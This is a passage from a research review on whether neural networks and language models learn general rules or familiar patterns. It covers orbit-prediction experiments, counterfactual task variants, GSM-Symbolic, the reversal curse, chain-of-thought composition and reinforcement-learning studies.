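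F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, it implies Kepler's ellipses. A network could predict orbits perfectly in Kepler's way and be no help with forces.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on these sequences. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

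Here the state consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. These are continuous, so the researchers replaced the 0s and 1s with linear functions of the state. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state. When the oracle gives similar outputs for two inputs, the network should too. It often did not, and it also gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

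The researchers next tested whether the network could predict forces directly. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the time points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the predictions. They repeated the search on five samples, which they call galaxies, and got five different laws. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the star's mass. When they ran the search on predictions from an oracle given the true state, it produced Newton's law all five times.

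The five formulas aren't evidence that the transformer contains five laws, though Vafa and colleagues say it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Each galaxy was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one network made all the predictions, so it can't have switched laws from one galaxy to the next. More likely, no short formula describes its predictions, and the search fitted the quirks of each sample. The network still failed to learn Newton's law.

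The task might also be impossible, because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the network can't work out m₁ from the positions. The researchers therefore included two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the distance to account for. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

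Three large language models did little better. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models only had to notice that the numbers were proportional to 1/r². Most of their predictions were poor, but all three models are now well out of date.

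### Coordinates, noise and a short memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to the design of the experiment and propose three changes.

Liu and colleagues first examined the tokens. Each token stands for a coordinate bin and starts training with its own random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and used a linear probe to read each bin's coordinate from its vector, with an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's estimates, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

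To see what makes such a map form, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times larger, and making up for that takes about 2.2 times as much data. Reducing the number of bins helped much more than widening the vectors.

This is good evidence that the bin vectors form a poor map, but weaker evidence that the poor map caused the bad forces. A network that predicts positions with an R² above 0.9999 must recover locations quite accurately somewhere in its later layers.

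The second change feeds in coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it made predictions worse. Liu and colleagues found that this happened because small errors build up when a network continues an orbit from its own outputs, until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to predict from imperfect input. With a moderate amount of noise, numerical coordinates gave smaller errors than the best choice of tokens at every data size they tried.

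The resulting network represented orbits more as Kepler described them, by their ellipses, than as Newton did, by the force. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The change was gradual across the context lengths in between.

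Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. If Δ is a short time step and a is the acceleration, then

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ²a(t), with a = −GM r/|r|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star and M is the star's mass. Take a circular orbit with GM = 1 and Δ = 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

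### How much the design gives away

A network given only two positions almost has to compute something like the acceleration, because that is the only part of the formula missing from its input. The experimenters chose two because they knew that Newton's equation needs the current position and the previous one. This choice gave the network the form of the law, though it still had to learn the inverse-square rule from the orbits.

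The simpler data also helped. In Liu and colleagues' data, every planet orbits the same star, fixed at the origin, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. In the original data, the stars differ in mass by up to a factor of ten. A context of two positions would not be enough there, because two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, but working out the strength of the star's pull takes at least a third.

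Models with longer contexts also predicted orbits better, even in the simplified setting. Liu and colleagues suggest that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating the next point from two. If so, a developer who picks the model with the lowest prediction error will pick one that uses Kepler's method. This is another case in which the best predictor of a sequence differs from the best model of the process behind it.

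These results also don't answer the original question about transfer. Liu and colleagues use probes to decode forces from the short-context network, but they don't report fine-tuning it on a few labelled forces.

### Whether the structure is absent or unused

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may damage what it is meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, make this case against the orbit experiment. They repeated it with a transformer of the same size, but also kept a copy of the pretrained network frozen and trained a linear probe on one of its late layers. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the average correlations with the true force were:

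| Method | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After full fine-tuning, the late layers encoded speed and distance from the star less clearly. The fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, and Internò and colleagues argue that such narrow data made the network more likely to discard variables needed elsewhere. But the correlations for speed and distance fell by only about 0.15, which seems too little to explain the whole collapse.

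Fine-tuning can also make it seem that a network learned structure in pretraining when it did not. In a simulated supernova, the pretrained networks predicted badly and probes on the frozen networks detected almost nothing. Full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71, evidently by teaching the networks the task from scratch.

The claim that the frozen network contains Newton's law is harder to accept. Symbolic regression's best formula for the probe's output added a 1/r² term to a separate term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². On the real solar system, the correlation for Venus was only about 0.4. The probe also learned from 10,000 trajectories, so its success doesn't show that the network could extrapolate from a handful of labels.

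A probe can be accurate even if the network hasn't learned the quantity being probed. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), two of whom also worked on the orbit reanalysis, show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a wide enough network with random weights allows accurate linear readout of almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, about 100 units were enough. They suggest also predicting the activations from the quantity. With 1,024 units, the two hidden variables explained 99% of the variation in the activations of a network trained with strong weight decay, but only about 20% in a random one. Their experiments don't include orbits, but the same check would show whether force is a major feature of the orbit network or just one of many quantities that a probe can extract from it.

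Fine-tuning can bypass a good map that a network already has. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The input named each city only by a code, yet the network's activations formed a recognisable world map. Park then fine-tuned the network on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on angles, it could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. When Park fine-tuned on pairs of tasks, the errors in the new cities' decoded locations were nearly ten times larger if the pair included distance. A network that had seen the invented cities from the start placed them as well as any others, so their location in the Atlantic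 didn't cause the errors.

Changes to pretraining can make the structure easier to use in fine-tuning. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins, next-token prediction and a transformer of about the same size. They fine-tuned each version of the model on 25 labelled forces per orbit and measured how well the predicted directions matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The plain version averaged 0.34. A version that predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and also learned to predict how its own internal state would change as the planet moved, averaged 0.54. It also scored higher than the plain version when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, with 0.41 against 0.27.

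The plain version's score is striking because the force always points straight at the star, so the network needed only the two positions in its input to get the direction right. The version that predicted orbits most accurately was also not the one that learned force directions best. These force results come from one pretraining run per version, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Failure after fine-tuning therefore shows that the structure didn't guide learning under that procedure, which is what Vafa and colleagues set out to test, but the network may still contain the structure. Fine-tuning the orbit model to predict forces produces bad predictions, regardless of what a probe could have read from the model beforehand. To show that the original network had usable knowledge of the mechanics, researchers could freeze it, train a small readout on as few labels as the fine-tuning used, and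 then edit the encoded force to see whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

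## Familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem in large language models

The researchers who trained the taxi and orbit networks generated the data themselves, so they knew which inputs were new. Outsiders can rarely check this for a large language model. If the training text included a test question and its answer (contamination), the model may repeat the answer from memory. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) warn that contamination may get worse as models grow, because larger training sets contain more test questions and larger models can memorise more of them.

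One way around this is to give the model two versions of a task that need the same procedure, one of them much rarer in ordinary text. On the line, for example, an experimenter could tell the model that "left" and "right" have swapped meanings. The counter then needs only a change of sign, while all 56 entries in the lookup table have to change. The rare version can appear in the training data, but it should be about as hard as the common one, which is difficult to guarantee.

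### Addition in base 9

Wu and colleagues describe a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w stands for the conditions that apply. When the task is addition, x is a pair of numbers and w is the base. Base 9 carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 is 100 in base 9 and 89 in base 10.

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all from 2023, on 11 tasks with usual and altered conditions. To check that a model had understood the altered conditions, they also asked an easier question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right. Its accuracy on addition, when told to think step by step, was:

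| Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, no examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Two digits, one worked example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| Two digits, 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Four digits, no examples | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

The first row is good evidence that familiarity matters. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this, since base 16 needs six digits beyond 0 to 9.

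Other tasks showed similar gaps. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of Python programs, but only 24.8% when told that list elements were numbered from 1 instead of 0. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense. It placed objects correctly on a map 98% of the time with the usual compass directions, 71% with north and south swapped, and 23% with east and west swapped. The north–south swap may have reduced accuracy less because some plotting software has an upside-down vertical axis.

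Wu and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned to some extent but also relied on procedures tied to the usual conditions. They doubt that more examples would close the gap on addition problems, because the gains were levelling off by sixteen examples. Still, the examples raised accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% without any change to the weights. They showed the working, so they may have taught GPT-4 the procedure or prompted it to use one it already had.

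Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't perfectly fair. Sums have slightly more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit symbol. They also didn't test people, though they expect people could adapt to the new conditions given enough time. The models tested are now more than three years old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

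### Common and rare ciphers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the next-token training objective to predict where a model would fail. They expected a model to do better on common tasks, because it sees more examples of them. They also expected it to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer and its probability should be irrelevant.

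Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of these shifts but fewer than 3% with any other. The pattern was similar on other tasks:

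| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

GPT-4 has trouble sorting words into reverse alphabetical order, but this probably isn't a general difficulty with sorting backwards. Sorting numbers is a useful control, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% in one direction and 80% in the other.

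McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output).

For a cipher, the first factor measures how well a sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the sentence is as text. If a model decoded perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong sentence, and the second would make no difference. But if the model is unsure of a few letters, the right sentence might fit only 20 times better than a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more common, the model will favour the wrong sentence by five to one.

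GPT-4's results fit this account. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was unlikely. It wrongly turned "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users", which is still made of real words. The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences, it got 21% of the likely ones right and 11% of the unlikely ones.

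The researchers used simple prompts, and they claim only that language models do worse on the rare tasks, not that the models can't do them. A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. It did almost equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. The difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i".

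On shift ciphers, o1-preview was still more accurate when the answer was more likely, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model formed 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter ones correctly, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second kind. One version of a task could therefore still be harder for a newer model that scores perfectly on both. These results are from September 2024, and o1-preview is also well out of date.

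### School mathematics with the details changed

GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the centre of their scores on the new versions, which could be a sign of contamination. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, the overall drop was negligible.

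Scores also varied between the 50 sets of 100 questions. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile reasoning, because a change of names wouldn't affect a student who understood the mathematics.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, used the paper as a case study in why evaluations need better statistics. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. At 90% accuracy, the gap is still about 13 points. The observed gaps are therefore no larger than we would expect from a model that makes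 occasional mistakes at random.

The drop from the original questions is harder to dismiss. If each model were equally likely to score above or below the centre, the chance of at least 21 of the 25 scoring above it would be about 1 in 2,200. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so their results aren't independent, and those questions may have been a little easier. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) examines this possibility by testing the drop separately for each model and checking whether larger numbers in the new versions account for it.

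The best-known part of *GSM-Symbolic* adds an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. It generally didn't help to include in the prompt eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally.

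*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a rerun from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the problems with irrelevant remarks, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. But many of the remarks could reasonably change the answer, such as the remark that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". GPT-5.5 then removed every problem with a remark that might matter. On the remaining 117, accuracy fell by at most two points, which was not statistically significant.

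GPT-4o was also in the original study, so its recovery can't be due to progress in the models. If the two sets of problems were similar, the rerun is therefore good evidence that ambiguous remarks caused much of the original drop. Still, 117 problems may be too few to detect a small effect, and the filter may have kept the remarks that were easiest to ignore. A second model acting as judge would have kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, though the drop wasn't significant on that set either. It is also hard to defend 185 as an answer to the kiwi problem, since small kiwis still count toward the total.

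Rewriting a problem in emotional language is a milder change. *TEMPER* (2026) reports that doing this to GSM8K problems significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of 14 open models. GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 lost 1 to 3 points, which wasn't statistically significant with 200 to 400 problems.

Altered tests can become contaminated too. Apple published the templates for *GSM-Symbolic* in 2024, so a newer model may have trained on the altered problems as well as the originals.

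### Facts learned in one direction

A fact can be familiar to a model in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

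A model might do better on questions about celebrities than on questions about their parents for many reasons, so the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Some people appeared only with the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others only with the description first. Each description fitted just one person, so the reversed fact followed. The fine-tuned models still failed to give the name when asked who directed the film.

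*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the problem partly to the training objective. Because the name comes first in the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the loss rewards the network for predicting the film from the name, but never for predicting the name from the film. The two-step facts in the earlier experiments had a similar limitation, since the network could use a fact only in the layers where training had stored it.

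More text doesn't necessarily teach a model to recall facts in both directions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that a few facts appear very often in text while most are rare, so many will appear in only one direction even in trillions of tokens. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed facts, even with the same total computation.

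Berglund and colleagues note that a model can reverse a statement when the original sentence is in the prompt. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave models the same new facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models made reversals and simple deductions more flexibly from the prompt, though fine-tuning could also support reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Models also generalised better from fine-tuning when the training data included inferences that a model had made from facts in the prompt. So a model may fail on a reversed fact because of how its weights store the fact, even if it has a general rule for reversing statements.

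### Right definitions, wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) questions whether exams designed for people can show that a language model understands a concept. An examiner can't test every use of a concept, so exams rely on a few "keystone" questions. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good questions catch all of them. A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, and so pass the keystone questions without being able to use the concept. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

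"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. A model first defined a concept. If the definition was correct, it then had to recognise examples, produce its own or edit a text to fit the concept. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time but applied them much less reliably. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, though it recognised this when asked.

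In the rhyme example, GPT-4o could define the scheme and spot the error, and failed only at producing a suitable word. That points to a different problem from the one the name suggests, which is that there is no understanding behind the definition. Writers also make mistakes that they notice on rereading. The method assumes that people who can define a concept can usually apply it, which seems doubtful for some concepts, since many students can define a cognitive bias and still miss it in a story. To show that models differ from people in this respect, researchers would have to test both on the same definitions and applications.

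The results show that a model's correct definition of a concept is weak evidence that the model can use it. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may be quite different now.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently current models answer questions that most people find easy. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The researchers wrote new questions to avoid contamination and have released only about 20% of them.

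Google DeepMind tested 18 models on its "Humanity's First Exam". The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When the scoring required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, these five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score. Smaller, faster models did much worse, and one scored 18.6%.

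Some drop is inevitable, because a model with a 97% chance of getting any question right will get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time if its errors are independent. The average of 85.8% is not far below that, so occasional slips on many questions could account for most of the drop. Given several tries, each of the five best models also succeeded at least once in every group of questions, so they seem to have most of the necessary abilities, though one success in a group doesn't show that a model can do every variant.

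Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions about visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. A model that misreads the colour of a letter may still follow the instructions perfectly, so these errors are weak evidence of whether it has learned the rules of a task. The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because it includes an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries.

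### Missing rules or unreliable use

A model that makes errors on unfamiliar versions of a problem may lack a general rule, or it may have one and use it unreliably. In the second case, a hint or more time to work should help.

GPT-4's results on ciphers look most like a missing rule. Anyone who can undo a shift of 1 can undo a shift of 2 by doing it twice, but GPT-4 usually managed the first and almost never the second. It apparently had separate procedures for the common shifts. However, the prompts were simple, and step-by-step instructions might have helped. Its errors in base 9 look more like unreliable use of a rule it had learned, unless the worked examples supplied the rule. Only testing the network's internals could settle which explanation is right.

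People also make errors when a familiar problem changes slightly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 open models on everyday problems about cause and effect. The researchers changed one word in a problem so that the right answer changed too. In one case, the change meant that some soup should get colder, but people and models tended to miss this. The models also made many of the same mistakes as one another.

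The people weren't just guessing or failing to pay attention. When they saw the problems again, their accuracy correlated with their accuracy the first time (r = 0.60), and they were about 3.8 times as likely to make an error on the second try if they had made one on the first.

Presumably everyone in the study knew that soup can cool down. Their mistakes show that someone can know how a situation works and still give the answer that fits its more familiar version, so the same mistake in a model doesn't prove that the model lacks that knowledge. But people and models may make the mistake for different reasons. The similarity also concerns everyday cause and effect, so we can't assume that people would show anything like GPT-4's gap between a shift of 1 and a shift of 2.

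## Written reasoning, reinforcement learning and novel problems

A model that writes out its working could decode a cipher with a shift of 2 by undoing a familiar shift of 1, writing down the result, and then undoing a shift of 1 again. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to train models to choose such steps well. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only lets it apply patterns it already has to more problems.

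### A three-step problem worked both ways

Take three operations on a string: drop the vowels, move the first letter to the end, and add a mirror image. A model that writes down each step turns "orbit" into the answer like this:

1. Drop the vowels: rbt.
2. Move the first letter to the end: btr.
3. Add the mirror image: btrrtb.

Each line is a problem with one operation and a short string. The model's training may have included thousands of such problems, even if it never included the three operations together.

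A direct model has to write "b" straight away. For a word with three consonants, it needs the rule "second, third, first, first, third, second", and it needs a longer rule for a word with four. The order of the operations also matters, because moving the first letter before dropping the vowels gives "rbttbr". With 25 operations there are 25³ = 15,625 sequences of three. A model that learned a separate rule for each sequence would have to practise nearly all of them, while a model that works step by step only has to learn the 25 operations and how to chain them.

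A direct model could in principle carry out the three steps in successive layers, but each layer would need its own copy of every operation. That requirement stopped Wang and colleagues' network from combining some of its two-step facts. Writing down "rbt" puts it back into the input, so the whole network can work on the next step. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Schapire, Foster and Krishnamurthy describe this kind of composition as a key mechanism behind written reasoning, and study mathematically when splitting a problem up makes it easier to learn.

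A model that writes out its steps still has to choose the right ones, and Pruthi and colleagues found that such models can fail when a known operation appears in an unfamiliar position.

### Written steps under controlled shifts

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written reasoning (chain of thought) works only close to the training distribution. They trained small language models from scratch on two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each example applied two operations in a row and showed the string in between.

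The models got every answer right for pairs of operations they had trained on. When they trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. If the missing pair moved the letters twice, the models always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave a wrong answer. In another test, the models trained on two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. They always gave the right answer after writing a wrong intermediate string, because both orders produce the same result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way). Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models copy the most similar training pattern, and that their apparent reasoning is a "brittle mirage".

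The models clearly did copy, but little in the training data favoured doing anything else. Training left out the combination of two letter moves, so whenever a letter move came first, an alphabet shift followed. The rule "after a letter move, shift the alphabet" therefore fitted the data as well as "do whatever the second instruction names", which makes the test unfair by Geiger and colleagues' definition. Fine-tuning also repaired the failure quickly when as little as 0.015% of the data came from the missing pair, as we would expect if the models had lacked only the evidence to choose between the two rules.

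The length tests have the same weakness. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had also found that transformers don't extend a counting task to new lengths when all training sequences have the same length.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the average loss on test data. With high probability,

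R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where B is the largest possible loss, n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For a pair of operations that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the worst possible loss. The theorem is then compatible with total failure and with perfect success, so it doesn't predict the collapse.

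### The puzzle dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models that reason in writing with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The tests used puzzles whose size could be increased gradually, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. On small puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, written reasoning helped. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues attributed to fundamental limitations that both share.

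*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), one of whose authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the study confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. A model that has to list every move may run out of space, and the comment argues that some models stopped early to avoid this. It also objects that automatic marking can fail to detect when a puzzle has no solution. Under the classic rules, for example, six or more jealous couples cannot cross a river in a boat that holds three. The comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, which could include a short program that generates the moves.

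Errors also accumulate over so many moves, as they do in long multiplication. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake will solve about 36% of ten-disk puzzles but under 2% of twelve-disk ones.

But the objections don't cover every failure of this kind. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) saw a similar decline on generated mathematics problems and checked that typical solutions fitted within the models' output limits. The models failed every attempt at the highest level of one counting problem, although a standard method needs to track only 36 cases. When DeepSeek-R1 got the rank of a matrix wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its working on the easiest problems but less than 40% on harder ones, with guesses about the answer taking its place. Its calculations were more accurate on the harder problems. It seems to have stopped using the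 method before running out of space. This is a real failure, but failing to persist with a procedure is different from not having one. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before and are now well out of date.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program marks each one. Let rᵢ be 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then gives each answer the weight

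Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the marks. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and the others less likely. The marks contain no information about which steps to take. If all 16 answers are wrong, the problem teaches the model nothing.

Critics argue that reinforcement learning can only make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this claim on Llama-3.1-8B with 25 string operations under meaningless names such as "func_16". They first taught the model what each operation does, then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways. They tested the copies on combinations of operations that this second stage had not used.

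Reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but the model solved fewer than 25% of problems with two operations and almost none with three. Training on pairs of operations helped much more with longer problems, raising accuracy from 5% to about 30% on problems with three operations and from 1% to 15% on problems with four.

The researchers also trained a copy of the model on the same pairs by rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes answers and then learns from the correct ones by next-token prediction. The copy reached only 15% on pairs and never passed 2.6% on three operations, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. This may be because rejection fine-tuning discards wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning makes them less likely.

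Training on pairs also changed the errors on three-operation problems. Before it, more than half the answers ignored the combination altogether, for instance by applying just one operation. Afterwards none did, and 55% of the answers followed the right plan but got a single operation wrong.

This skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems, and 35% after reinforcement learning on string combinations alone. A model with the string training but without the Countdown basics failed completely. Composition therefore seems to be partly a general skill, but it only helps a model that already knows the basics of the new task.

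### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu compared the two kinds of training on older compositional tests in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. Both models started with supervised training, because reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable. It then continued with one of two rewards: a mark for a fully correct answer, or partial credit for the right parts and the right structure. The percentages of exactly correct answers were:

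| Test | Llama: supervised | Llama: right or wrong | Llama: partial credit | Qwen: supervised | Qwen: right or wrong | Qwen: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer answers | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
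| GeoQuery, longer answers | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

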